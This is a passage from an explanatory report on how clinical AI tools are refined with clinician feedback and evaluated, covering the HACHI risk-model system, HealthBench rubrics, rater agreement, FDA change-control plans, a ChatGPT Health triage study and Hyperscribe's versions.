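They also tried group relative policy optimization, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each case and training favours those that score above the group's average. This version had the highest average accuracy, 77.1%. Doctors then compared answers to 100 cases without knowing where each came from. They chose the fine-tuned model's answer 51.2% of the time, the reinforcement-learning version's 26.2% and the original doctors' plan 22.7%. They didn't rate the DPO version. The reinforcement-learning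 version was less than half a percentage point more accurate than the fine-tuned model, so the doctors weren't giving up much accuracy for explanations they found clearer, though Liu and colleagues call their preference a paradox.

### HACHI: revising a risk model in rounds

Preference training takes many judgements, but a few people can refine a risk model in an afternoon if they can read it. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026) built a system around this idea, called HACHI, at the University of California, San Francisco, and described it in *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models*. HACHI uses an AI agent, a language model that carries out a series of steps by itself, to build a risk model from clinical notes.

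The agent extracts key phrases from the notes and finds which ones are associated with the disease. It turns them into yes/no questions about the patient, answers each question for every note, and fits a simple model that adds up the weighted answers. It then tries replacing each question in turn and keeps a replacement if it improves the model's predictions. Clinicians and data scientists review the result and revise the agent's instructions, or sometimes the data or the code, for the next round.

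The first task was to predict which children with a head injury had a traumatic brain injury, so that some of the others could avoid the radiation of a CT scan. The team of a paediatric emergency clinician, a clinical data analyst and three data scientists asked for a model with five questions. They began with 400 children who had a traumatic brain injury and 400 who didn't. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

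With the default instructions, the first model scored a surprising 0.92. One of its questions was whether the note mentioned a brain bleed, which doctors usually learn about from the scan. Many children had come from another hospital with the diagnosis already made. Another was whether the note mentioned the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, regardless of the child's score. The answer reflected how staff write notes more than the child's condition.

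For round 2, the team excluded children who already had scan results and told the agent to ask only about the patient. The AUC fell to 0.90, but the model was better, because the earlier AUC partly reflected a diagnosis that someone had already written down. If the team had accepted only changes that raised the AUC, it would have kept this flaw.

In round 2's model, a normal coma score in a child of two or older raised the predicted risk, which made no clinical sense. For round 3, the data scientists made the agent reject any question whose effect was the opposite of what the language model predicted on medical grounds. The overall AUC stayed at 0.90, but when the team split the results by campus, it was 0.93 at Oakland and only 0.71 at Mission Bay, which supplied a quarter of the patients. Loss of consciousness, the strongest predictor, predicted risk well at Oakland, a trauma centre that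 sees more severe cases, but poorly at Mission Bay. In round 4, the team gave the two campuses equal weight. Mission Bay's AUC rose to 0.80, Oakland's stayed at 0.93, and the overall AUC was 0.91.

The most widely used rule, PECARN, scored 0.75 on the same kind of notes, and a model built from a one-off list of predictors scored 0.88. PECARN's designers wanted it to miss almost no injuries, so a fairer comparison is specificity, the share of uninjured children a model correctly clears. With thresholds that caught about 91% of injuries, the round 4 model cleared 81% of uninjured children and the one-off list cleared 64%. PECARN cleared 56%, though it caught 94% of injuries. These figures are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the round 4 model's specificity runs from 55% to 88%.

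The second task was to predict which adults would develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, within seven days of general surgery. A team with one anaesthetist used preoperative notes for 800 patients who developed it and 800 who didn't, and asked the agent for ten questions. The initial instructions limited the agent to characteristics of the patient, although the type of operation often matters more. For round 2, the team added the type of operation to the instructions, asked for more specific questions and included examples the anaesthetist suggested.

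The team worried that two clinicians might answer a vague question differently, so in round 3 they required precise definitions, such as a heart rate above 100. They also told the agent to consider medicines taken at home, which the anaesthetist suspected might matter. In the final ten questions, such medicines appear only as a sign of high blood pressure. The table gives the AUC for each round and baseline, first for the period the team worked with and then for later patients.

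| Model | January 2016 to March 2024 | April to December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| HACHI, round 1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| HACHI, round 2 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| HACHI, round 3 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| One-off list of 30 predictors | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Kheterpal model (an existing risk score) | 0.64–0.66 | 0.67 |

The later patients are the better test, because the team developed the model on the earlier ones. Among the later patients, the whole gain came in round 2. Round 3's precise definitions didn't improve the predictions, though they may make the model easier to use consistently. Part of round 2's gain came from lifting a restriction in the starting instructions, and the team made three changes at once, so nobody can tell how much the anaesthetist's own suggestions contributed. The gain probably didn't come from more searching by the agent, because Feng and colleagues found no significant improvement when they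 let it run for longer. The one-off lists also don't represent a clinician's first attempt well, since they came largely from OpenEvidence, an AI service for doctors.

The team spent only one to two hours on review in each round. In *More Than "Means to an End"* (Sivaraman, Vossler and colleagues, 2026), members of the HACHI team add that they might have spotted the leaked diagnoses sooner if everyone could have seen when staff wrote each note. Users also can't yet directly edit the wording of individual questions. Each of the two tasks relied on past records and one clinician, both from the same university, so another team might arrive at different models.

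### Whether clinicians can rank prediction models

Clinicians can read a HACHI model and object to a question in it, but many other risk models combine dozens of predictors in ways nobody can follow by eye. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, tested two ways of using clinicians' knowledge in such a model, which predicted whether a man treated for prostate cancer would be alive ten years later.

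Researchers asked five clinicians for rules and used their answers to list nine predictors, including age, tumour stage and the blood marker PSA, for which a higher value should never raise predicted survival. An ordinary model trained on about 68,000 patients broke this rule for several of the predictors. A version constrained to obey the rules was just as accurate (both had an AUC of 0.77). In repeated tests with smaller training sets, the constrained version did better with 100 or 200 patients and about equally well with more. Reversing the rules lowered accuracy at every training-set size, so the model could not be made to follow just any rule without losing accuracy.

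They then tested whether clinicians could use predictions for individual patients to tell the two versions apart, since clinicians' preferences could not train such a model otherwise. Six clinicians each compared the models' predictions for 36 patients. For each patient, they saw two bar charts, one per model, of the five predictors that had most influenced the prediction, and picked the chart that showed the better prediction. They chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 54.2%), which is not distinguishable from chance. But the odds of choosing it rose by about a third for each unit of difference between the two models on the researchers' scale (p = 0.031).

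Vallon and colleagues regard this as first evidence that clinicians' rankings could one day be used to train risk models. The evidence is thin, because clinicians did no better than chance overall even though the researchers had deliberately picked pairs of models that differed a lot. The charts may partly explain this. The rules concern how a prediction changes as, for example, the tumour stage rises, and a chart for one patient at one stage can't show that. For models like these, asking clinicians for rules looks more productive than asking them for rankings.

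### When a changed tool counts as a new one

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software intended to diagnose or treat disease. A manufacturer must generally apply to the FDA again when a change affects what the device is for or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. For smaller changes, the manufacturer mainly needs to keep a record.

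Since December 2022, the law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the FDA authorizes both, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without applying again. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks.

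A company that sells a tool for spotting collapsed lungs might plan to retrain it on X-rays from new makes of scanner. The plan would set a pass mark in advance. For instance, the new version might have to find at least as many collapsed lungs as the old one without raising more false alarms. According to the FDA's 2024 version of the same guidance, the test images should generally come from several hospitals that supplied none of the training data. If the new version passes, the company can release it. Teaching the tool to also find broken ribs would change what it is for, so the company would have to apply again unless that change had been authorized.

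A plan for changing a tool can cover changes made by people or automatically by software. A competitor that seeks clearance by showing its product is equivalent to the tool must compare the product with the version of the tool that existed before any changes under the plan.

*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025 had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The researchers who counted them don't know why so few did.

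Tools built on language models may be harder to plan for. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, which produce text or other content. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes the FDA's concern that these devices can change through their underlying model, prompts, retrieved material and interface. The discussion paper sets no rules, and Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that formal guidance is still to come.

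These questions don't apply to many clinical AI tools. A documentation assistant that only drafts notes probably isn't a medical device, since it isn't meant to diagnose or treat. The law also excludes some software that gives clinicians recommendations, provided that the clinicians can check the basis for the recommendations and the software doesn't analyse medical images.

Mondaq's *FDA Loosens The Reins* describes how the FDA gave developers more freedom to change software without its review in January 2026. Under its earlier guidance, software had to offer a list of options to qualify, and risk scores didn't qualify at all. The FDA now chooses not to enforce device rules on software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, and it gives a risk score as another example of software it may treat this way. Suppliers of such tools can change a prompt or retrain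 a model without FDA review, so they and the hospitals that buy the tools are responsible for checking that the new version is better.

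## Clinicians' judgement as a measure of quality

To check whether a new version of a tool is better, a supplier or hospital needs a standard to judge it by. Some tasks come with one. A biopsy shows whether a shadow on a scan was cancer, and it is usually clear within days whether a patient developed sepsis. Exam questions have an answer key, but the best models now score so high that the results do little to distinguish them. The InclusionMed Collaboration (2026), in *InclusionMed*, ran eight current models on three tests of medical knowledge and then dropped all three, because the top three models on each scored at least 85 out of 100.

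Most of what documentation assistants and language-model advisers produce cannot be checked against a single correct answer. If a parent asks about a child's fever, one good doctor might begin with questions and another might explain when to go to hospital. A good note on the same visit could be five lines long or 30. The patient's outcome is a poor guide to the quality of a single answer, since most people recover even after bad advice and some get worse after good advice. Developers therefore ask clinicians whether an output is good and treat their judgement as the standard. The obvious first check on that standard is to have two clinicians rate the same answers and see how often they agree.

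### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose two doctors each accept or reject the same 100 answers.

| | Doctor B accepts | Doctor B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor A accepts | 70 | 10 |
| Doctor A rejects | 10 | 10 |

Two doctors give the same verdict on 80 of 100 answers, so their agreement is 0.80. But each doctor accepts 80% of the answers, and two people who accepted 80% at random would also agree often. They would both accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the answers and both reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.68.

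Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

Kappa depends on the mix of answers as well as on the doctors. If both had accepted 40 answers and both had rejected 40, with the other 20 split as before, agreement would still be 0.80, but chance agreement would be only 0.50 and kappa would be 0.60. A tool that rarely goes wrong can therefore produce a low kappa even when its raters seldom disagree. The full table is more informative than either agreement or kappa. In the original table, 30 answers were rejected by at least one doctor, but only 10 of those were rejected by both.

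Disagreement between doctors makes small improvements hard to see. Suppose every answer is either acceptable or not, and each doctor misjudges both kinds at random and at the same rate. An error rate of about 11% would produce the table above if about 89% of the answers were truly acceptable. If a refinement raised that share by 10 percentage points, the share a doctor accepted would rise by only 7.7 points, because the doctor would wrongly reject some of the newly acceptable answers and had already wrongly accepted some of them before they improved.

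If one doctor judged each of 1,000 answers from each version, the developer would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of about 6 points at the usual 5% significance level. With error-free verdicts, a gain of about 4 points would be enough.

Rating more answers, or having more doctors rate each one, reduces random error in the ratings. It doesn't resolve disagreements that come from different ideas of good care, such as how readily to send people to hospital. If the doctors all make the same mistake, more ratings won't correct it, and agreement will be high even though the standard is wrong.

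### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, turns doctors' judgement into a test that anyone can rerun. OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries on 5,000 health conversations, and the model being tested answers the last message in each. The doctors wrote a rubric for every conversation. These rubrics contain 48,562 criteria in total, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a Chinese test of the same type.

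*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion carries points, which can be negative. An invented rubric for the parent of the feverish three-week-old might give 10 points for telling the parent to go to an emergency department now, 5 for explaining that fever may be the only sign of a serious infection at that age, 3 for asking how the baby is feeding, and −8 for suggesting paracetamol and waiting. An answer that gives the emergency advice and the explanation but doesn't ask about feeding gets 15 of a possible 18 points, or 0.83. An answer that gives the explanation but suggests paracetamol and waiting gets −3 points.

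A language model, GPT-4.1, rather than doctors, decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). Because doctors set the criteria in advance, developers can repeat the scoring as often as they like without asking doctors to judge again.

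OpenAI checked the grader, GPT-4.1, by comparing its verdicts with those of doctors. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as closely as doctors agreed with one another. That makes it a fair substitute for one more doctor, but this is reassuring only to the extent that doctors agree with one another. The comparison also covers only whether an answer met a criterion, so it doesn't show whether the criterion was a good one.

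*GAPS* (2025) objects to the criteria because people wrote and weighted them by hand, with no stated reason for ranking one above another and no formal link to medical evidence. It instead uses software to derive rubrics from clinical guidelines. This makes each criterion traceable, but experts write the guidelines too, and guidelines barely address much of what makes a conversation good, such as what to ask a worried parent first.

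### When doctors' edits stopped raising the score

OpenAI also had doctors write answers, some from scratch and some by editing a model's answer. The answers written from scratch scored lowest. The Decoder reports that doctors who edited answers from the models of September 2024 improved them. When OpenAI repeated the exercise with models from April 2025, the doctors' edits no longer raised the score. The models had improved quickly in the meantime, from 0.32 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to 0.60 for OpenAI's o3.

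The result could reflect how the rubrics award points, so it doesn't establish that doctors had nothing left to teach these models. An answer earns points for each thing it includes, so a doctor who cuts a long answer down to what the patient needs may lose points. OpenAI itself notes that doctors don't normally write chat replies. As with the doctors' edits to g-AMIE's notes, these edits may have helped in ways that the measure didn't pick up, or they may not have helped at all.

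HealthBench is now of little use for comparing models. In 2026, the InclusionMed team ran it on eight models, ranging from the strongest to small, cheap ones, and the standard deviation of the scores was 4 points or less.

### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026 OpenAI released a harder test, HealthBench Professional, based on clinicians' own conversations with ChatGPT. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026) describes how 190 physicians in 50 countries helped reduce 15,079 candidate conversations to 525. One physician wrote each conversation and its rubric, another reviewed them, and a third phase of review settled anything unclear. In about a third of the conversations, the physicians were trying to make the model fail. OpenAI also included difficult conversations at about 3.5 times their natural rate, so a score of 50 doesn't mean that half of everyday answers are bad.

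The grader is a stronger model, GPT-5.4. Answers lose 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. A 4,000-character answer therefore loses almost 6 points, so a developer can't raise the score just by making the model mention everything.

Physicians in the relevant specialty also wrote answers, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. The table compares their scores with those of GPT-5.4 and ChatGPT for Clinicians, a product that runs on GPT-5.4.

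| Type of task | ChatGPT for Clinicians | GPT-5.4 alone | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation about a patient's care | 51.0 | about 51 | 42.7 |
| Writing and documentation | 64.1 | 34.6 | 32.1 |
| Medical research | 67.0 | 58.1 | 56.3 |
| All tasks | 59.0 | 48.1 | 43.7 |

On questions about a patient's care, the clinicians' product did no better than its underlying model. Its lead comes from writing and research, where instructions about format and access to medical literature probably help most. The physicians' score of 32.1 for documentation is surprisingly low, since they write notes and letters every day. The rubrics probably give more points for fuller documents than doctors usually write, though it is also possible that most doctors document badly.

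The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* points out that OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0 in those runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8. The design may have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, because the physicians judged difficulty by how those models performed, so the test has extra cases that the models handled poorly.

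By November 2026, outsiders had run the test on newer models. The InclusionMed team broke down the results for the ten models that did best across its five tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the ten in all six named specialties, from 56.5 in paediatrics to 74.0 in obstetrics and gynaecology. All ten did better at communicating with patients than at any other skill. Their median score was 69.1 for communication, 55.5 for clinical decisions and 47.0 for medical calculations. Scores for safety and ethics ranged from 21.0 to 62.5. Some of these categories are small, so small differences between models within them mean little. For example, only 32 tasks across all five of the team's tests were mainly about communication.

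### OpenAI's physician reviews

Doctors also review OpenAI's models continuously. OpenAI reports in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) that its network of more than 260 physicians has reviewed over 700,000 example answers, marking where an answer missed context, sounded too sure or should have urged the person to seek care. OpenAI turns this feedback into rubrics, which its researchers use to see where models are improving. Most of the 700,000 reviews are therefore part of how the company develops its models and give the public no direct evidence of the models' quality.

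For a more direct comparison, OpenAI had physicians write answers to representative health questions, again without AI, and asked a separate panel to compare these with answers from several models. The panel reviewed 3,500 answers and rated those from GPT-5.5 Instant, then the model available to free ChatGPT users, above those from physicians and older models on every criterion. It also found fewer cases in which GPT-5.5 Instant missed a warning sign or failed to ask for context.

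OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, from October 2025, reported that more than 170 clinicians had helped the company define good answers to people who showed signs of psychosis, suicidal thinking or heavy emotional reliance on the chatbot. Psychiatrists and psychologists then rated more than 1,800 answers. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from an updated GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o, depending on the topic.

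The raters agreed 71% to 77% of the time, which is hard to interpret without knowing how many answers they rejected. For two raters giving yes-or-no verdicts, 74% agreement means a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.48 if each rejected half the answers, but 0.19 if each rejected a fifth. The drop in undesirable answers is large enough that random disagreement is unlikely to explain it. It would be very hard to tell whether a smaller change, say 5%, was real when raters differ this much.

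### Satisfaction and accuracy

A doctor can be satisfied with an answer because it is clear, courteous and well organized, without checking whether it is true. The Decoder reports that before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, doctors tried it in 6,924 conversations from their everyday work and rated 99.6% of the answers safe and accurate. The same product scored 59.0 on HealthBench Professional.

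Much of that gap exists because OpenAI filled the test with hard cases. But the two methods also catch different faults. A rubric lists in advance what the answer should contain, so an omission lowers the score, whereas a doctor reading the answer during a clinic can easily overlook it.

Since the leading models are best at communication, clinicians giving a general impression will probably rate them too highly. The doctors in the infertility study by Liu and colleagues, for instance, preferred the very slightly less accurate model. Developers can use both measures, but those who want to know about accuracy should ask about it separately, ideally one claim at a time.

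OpenAI has two measures that come closer to this. For 355 questions, three doctors independently named the correct sources, and ChatGPT for Clinicians cited those sources more often than human doctors did. Citing the right paper is a good sign, but an answer can still misreport its findings. OpenAI also uses software to flag possible factual errors in ChatGPT's real health conversations. OpenAI reports that the share of answers with at least one flagged problem fell by 71% in two months. This measure doesn't depend on anyone's satisfaction, but it includes false alarms and leaves out errors the software misses.

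### When the same group shapes the tool and defines success

Suppose the doctors who review a model's answers dislike any answer that doesn't recommend seeing a doctor, and the developers adjust the model until it nearly always does. If the same doctors write the rubrics and give points for that recommendation, the score goes up. The higher score shows only that the model better matches these doctors' preferences, not whether the extra visits help patients.

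Critics raised a similar worry when HealthBench came out, because OpenAI was using its own model, GPT-4.1, to grade its models. Girish Nadkarni, who heads AI at the Icahn School of Medicine in New York, warned that a model grader "may hide errors shared by both model and grader", according to HealthDay's *OpenAI releases HealthBench dataset to test AI in health care*. If GPT-4.1 wrongly classes a drug as safe in pregnancy, it may mark the same mistake by another OpenAI model as accurate. *ClinConsensus* uses two graders, GPT-5.1 and a small Qwen model trained under physicians' supervision, to reduce the chance that both miss the same error.

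Developers can also use raters who had no part in shaping the tool. OpenAI's panel didn't include the physicians who wrote the competing answers, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the panel's members had written rubrics or reviewed earlier models. New raters have no personal stake in the earlier feedback, but they may have the same training and habits as the doctors who gave it. If the company supplies the scoring instructions, the raters also apply the company's idea of a good answer.

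Blinding means hiding from the raters which version or author produced an answer, so that they don't favour the new version because they expect it to be better. It works well for comparing two versions of one model, but less well for comparing a model with a doctor, because raters who have used ChatGPT can often recognize its style. Blinding doesn't remove a preference that all the raters share, so in the invented case, blinded doctors would still reward the needless referrals.

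Outside tests are the strongest reply, provided the testers use their own standard. The InclusionMed team ran HealthBench Professional independently, but with OpenAI's rubrics and grader. The results confirm that outsiders can apply the test to any company's model, but they can't show whether the rubrics are right.

PhysicianBench, another of the five tests, is more independent of OpenAI. A model works through 100 cases in a simulated health record. Software checks whether it placed the right orders, and rubrics cover its reasoning and documentation. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 62% of the cases and Claude Opus 5.5 61%. GPT-6 Astra, which led in every specialty on OpenAI's test, completed 46% and came seventh of the ten. Navigating a record is a different skill from answering a question, so a hospital shouldn't choose a model for record work by its score on HealthBench Professional. For the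 same reason, GPT-6 Astra's lower rank on PhysicianBench isn't evidence that OpenAI's rubrics favour its own models.

### The ChatGPT Health triage test

The best-known outside test is of ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for the public that OpenAI launched on 7 January 2026. Two days later, a team that included Nadkarni began testing how well it judged urgency. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Medicine* in February, reported that the tool under-triaged 52% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed.

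The team wrote up 30 medical situations twice each, once with test results and examination findings and once without. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether someone else had commented on how serious the problem was, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. This produced 16 variants of each write-up and 960 answers in all. For each variant, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four options: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

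Three physicians, all co-authors of the paper, used clinical guidelines to set the correct option for each case. Their agreement was very high, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.90. But they worked from the same guidelines, which one of them had selected, so the figure doesn't show that three unconnected doctors would have agreed as closely.

The 52% comes from only two of the situations. In 33 of 64 answers, ChatGPT Health sent the patient to a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of to the emergency department. Of these, 28 were about a worsening asthma attack and five were about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. One of the journal's reviewers pointed out that the variants hardly changed the answers, so these weren't really 960 separate tests. At the reviewers' prompting, the team added four textbook emergencies (stroke,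 anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta), and ChatGPT Health got all 128 answers right. With those included, the error rate falls to 17% (33 of 192).

The asthma failure is still serious. The patient had used a rescue inhaler four times in 12 hours and had low oxygen and a raised carbon dioxide level, which in an asthma attack can mean that the patient is tiring. In the explanations Ramaswamy and colleagues reproduce, ChatGPT Health cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. It made this mistake in 28 of 32 answers, so the mistake was not due to a chance choice of wording.

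The ketoacidosis case is less clear. The patient had a blood pH of 7.31 and a ketone level of 2.8. The 2024 international consensus on diagnosis requires ketones of at least 3.0 and either a pH below 7.30 or low bicarbonate. Many doctors would send such a patient to hospital anyway, but the test treated this judgement as fact.

For 12 other situations, including suspected appendicitis and bleeding from the stomach, the physicians made the test more lenient by accepting either of the two most urgent options. ChatGPT Health's answers were within that range 99.5% of the time. Stricter physicians might have counted some of those answers as missed emergencies.

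ChatGPT Health also sometimes recommended more care than patients needed. In the four situations where staying at home was right, it recommended seeing a doctor in 65% of answers, and in 95% when the message contained no test results. Its crisis message for people with suicidal thoughts appeared inconsistently. For one patient who had identified a suicide method, it appeared in all 16 answers when the message described only symptoms and in none of the 16 when the message also contained normal medical data.

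Critics mostly objected to the prompt, which required the model to use only the information in the message, give exactly one letter, and choose even if it would normally ask questions first. Few patients write like that, and a reviewer suggested letting the model answer freely and having doctors grade the answers. The team replied that a fixed format made the answers comparable and that HealthBench also relies on artificial scenarios. They added that real messages would probably lead to more errors because they are less complete. They may be right, but a model that can ask a wheezing patient a follow-up question might make fewer errors.

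Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, argue that the test's format caused the failures. They repeated part of the test on 17 scenarios with five general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Their work is good reason to distrust the exact 52% figure, but they didn't retest ChatGPT Health, which ran on a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, during the original test.

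According to Pulse Today, OpenAI responded that the test didn't reflect how people typically use the product and that the company keeps updating the model. In June 2026 the company said GPT-5.5 Instant had become better at recognizing when someone may need urgent care. It based this claim on its own evaluations and panel of physicians, and it published no new results for the asthma case.

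## Testing whether feedback caused an improvement

OpenAI's newer models may well judge urgency better than its older ones, but that wouldn't show that the physicians' reviews caused the improvement. The company also changes how it trains its models between releases, so some improvement would probably have happened without the reviews. The same uncertainty applies to any tool that improves while clinicians are commenting on it.

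The effect of feedback is the difference between the refined tool and the same tool, at the same time, without the feedback. The tool without the feedback isn't simply last year's version. A company that receives no comments still installs newer base models and fixes the faults its own engineers find. A before-and-after comparison therefore adds two things together:

change over time = (refined tool now − unrefined tool now) + (unrefined tool now − unrefined tool before)

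The effect of feedback is the difference in error rate between the tool with the resulting fixes and the same tool without them, tested on the same visits. Suppose a documentation assistant makes a serious error in 15% of notes in September and, after three months of comments and fixes, in 6% of notes in December. The developer then runs a copy without the fixes on December's visits, using December's base model, and finds serious errors in 8% of notes. Feedback accounts for 2 of the 9 percentage points of improvement, and the other 7 would have occurred without it because the visits or the base model changed.

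The same definition works for patients' outcomes. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the effect of updating a risk model as E[Y(f₂(X))] − E[Y(f₁(X))]. X is what the model knows about a patient, f₁ and f₂ are the old and new models' decisions about whether to intervene, Y is the outcome that would follow, and E is the average over all patients. Each patient receives care under only one of the two models, so researchers have to estimate the difference by comparing groups.

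### What else changes over time

A tool may seem to improve after clinicians give feedback even if the feedback had no effect. The supplier may have updated the base model. Clinicians get used to the tool and learn to say their findings aloud, while those who dislike it stop using it. Winter brings more short visits for coughs, which are easy to document. The people who complain in December may also not be those who complained in September.

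A risk model can appear to become less accurate because it is helping staff prevent harm. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) explain in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* that when staff act on a prediction and prevent the harm, the prediction looks wrong afterwards. If a model flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would have had a complication, and early treatment prevents it in 10 of them, only 20 of the alerts will look correct. Retraining the model on those records would teach it that those 10 patients had been at low risk.

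### Hyperscribe's seven versions

Canvas Medical has published unusually detailed results for its documentation assistant, Hyperscribe. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how 20 clinicians wrote rubrics for the company's 823 test cases, 736 from real visits and 87 artificial. For each case, a clinician compared three to five drafts from different versions of the tool, picked the best and the worst, and then wrote the rubric. A language model used the rubric to score each of these two drafts three times. The team accepted the rubric only if the best draft's lowest score was above the worst draft's highest. Each case in the final test has two rubrics, written by different clinicians, for a total of 1,646.

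The team ran seven versions of Hyperscribe on all the cases. Each version wrote ten notes per case, five with OpenAI's models and five with Anthropic's.

| Version | Main change | Median score | Lower quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (starting point) | 84.0% | 54.2% |
| 2 | Prompts and guardrails | 83.9% | 50.7% |
| 3 | Stricter data format | 83.6% | 50.0% |
| 4 | Handling the note section by section | 83.3% | 58.5% |
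| 5 | Latest base models | 94.7% | 81.0% |
| 6 | Smaller models for simple steps, to save money | 94.8% | 81.0% |
| 7 | Shorter prompts, to save money | 94.3% | 80.0% |

The median stayed at 83% to 84% through three rounds of changes to the prompts and structure. It rose 11 points when the team installed newer base models, which OpenAI and Anthropic would have released regardless of feedback on Hyperscribe. Shah and colleagues conclude that better base models probably contributed more than the changes to prompts and structure. Those changes may still have helped with the weakest notes, since the lower quartile was higher in version 4 than in any earlier version.

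The most useful missing test would combine version 1's prompts and structure with version 5's base models. If that combination scored 94%, the redesign would have added almost nothing to the median. If it scored 88%, the redesign would have added about 7 points with the newer models, a gain that didn't appear with the older ones. Testing one more version would have cost about $3,600 in computing.

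The test can't show much further progress. From version 5 onwards, at least a quarter of the scores are 100%, and the two clinicians' rubrics agree less about which notes are better.

### The 107 comments

Clinicians sent 107 comments on Hyperscribe between September and December 2025. Error reports fell from 78.6% of comments in September to 30.0% in December, while positive remarks rose from 14.3% to 45.0%. Shah and colleagues treat this as evidence that their fixes worked.

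These figures are error reports divided by comments, whereas an error rate would be errors divided by visits. September's percentages would fit 11 error reports among 14 comments. If clinicians had sent 11 error reports again in December, along with 26 other comments, the share would have fallen to 30% with the same number of reported errors. December's percentages would also fit 6 error reports among 20 comments, but if visits had fallen from 1,000 in September to 400 in December, those 6 reports would be a higher rate per visit than September's 11.

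The commenters worked at practices that had adopted Hyperscribe early, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that keen users may be overrepresented. If frustrated clinicians stopped using the tool in October, the comments would have become more favourable even if nothing had been fixed. The base model probably also changed during those months, because the tool uses Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025.

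The comments may have improved the tool even though the rubric scores stayed flat. Twenty-two comments were about the controls and workflow. One clinician complained that a paused recording had to be resumed before it could be stopped, and the team replaced the text buttons with permanent play, pause and stop icons. The rubrics cover only the finished note, so this change couldn't have raised the scores, however much time it saved.

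To stop notes from attributing a relative's illness to the patient, the team changed the prompt and the speech-recognition supplier. The test cases start from finished transcripts, so the new supplier couldn't affect the scores. The new prompt could, but few comments mentioned this fault, and fixing a rare fault hardly changes a median, even if the fault is dangerous. Another 18 comments were about too much or too little detail. The team let clinicians add their own instructions, but notes earn no credit for matching one doctor's preferences when a different clinician wrote the rubric.

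These are good reasons to think that some comments led to improvements, but they don't show how large the improvements were. To find out, the company would need a measure suited to each repair. It could count how many times clinicians restart a recording per 100 visits, or play the tool test recordings in which relatives speak and count the illnesses it assigns to the wrong person.

The clinicians spent 919 hours over five months writing and checking the rubrics. Shah and colleagues put the cost at about $29.50 per rubric, at $100 an hour, but they divide by all 3,108 rubrics that passed the check. Dividing by the 1,646 in the final test gives about $56. A language model wrote one rubric per case for about two cents each. The clinicians used this time to measure the tool rather than correct it. The work was arguably worthwhile because the company learned that newer base models raised the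 tool's scores more than three rounds of redesign did.

### An experiment that isolates the corrections

In *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models*, Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) came much closer to measuring the effect of feedback alone. Their system answers questions about a table of 159 cancer trial records. It has to derive some answers that aren't in the table, such as which platinum drug a combination of treatments includes.

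After an expert corrects such answers, a language model writes a short program that reproduces the corrected values. If there are at least six different values, the system holds back 30% of them to test the program, and it generally keeps the program only if it gets at least 90% right. It then reuses the program for later questions of the same kind, without ever changing the language model's weights.

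The researchers used 299 questions to supply corrections and held out 1,201 others for testing. On the held-out questions, the F1 score rose by 7.0 points (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 8.6), from 77.9% to 84.9%. F1 combines the share of the system's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers that it finds. The model, the table and the questions were the same before and after, so the gain can be credited to the corrections.

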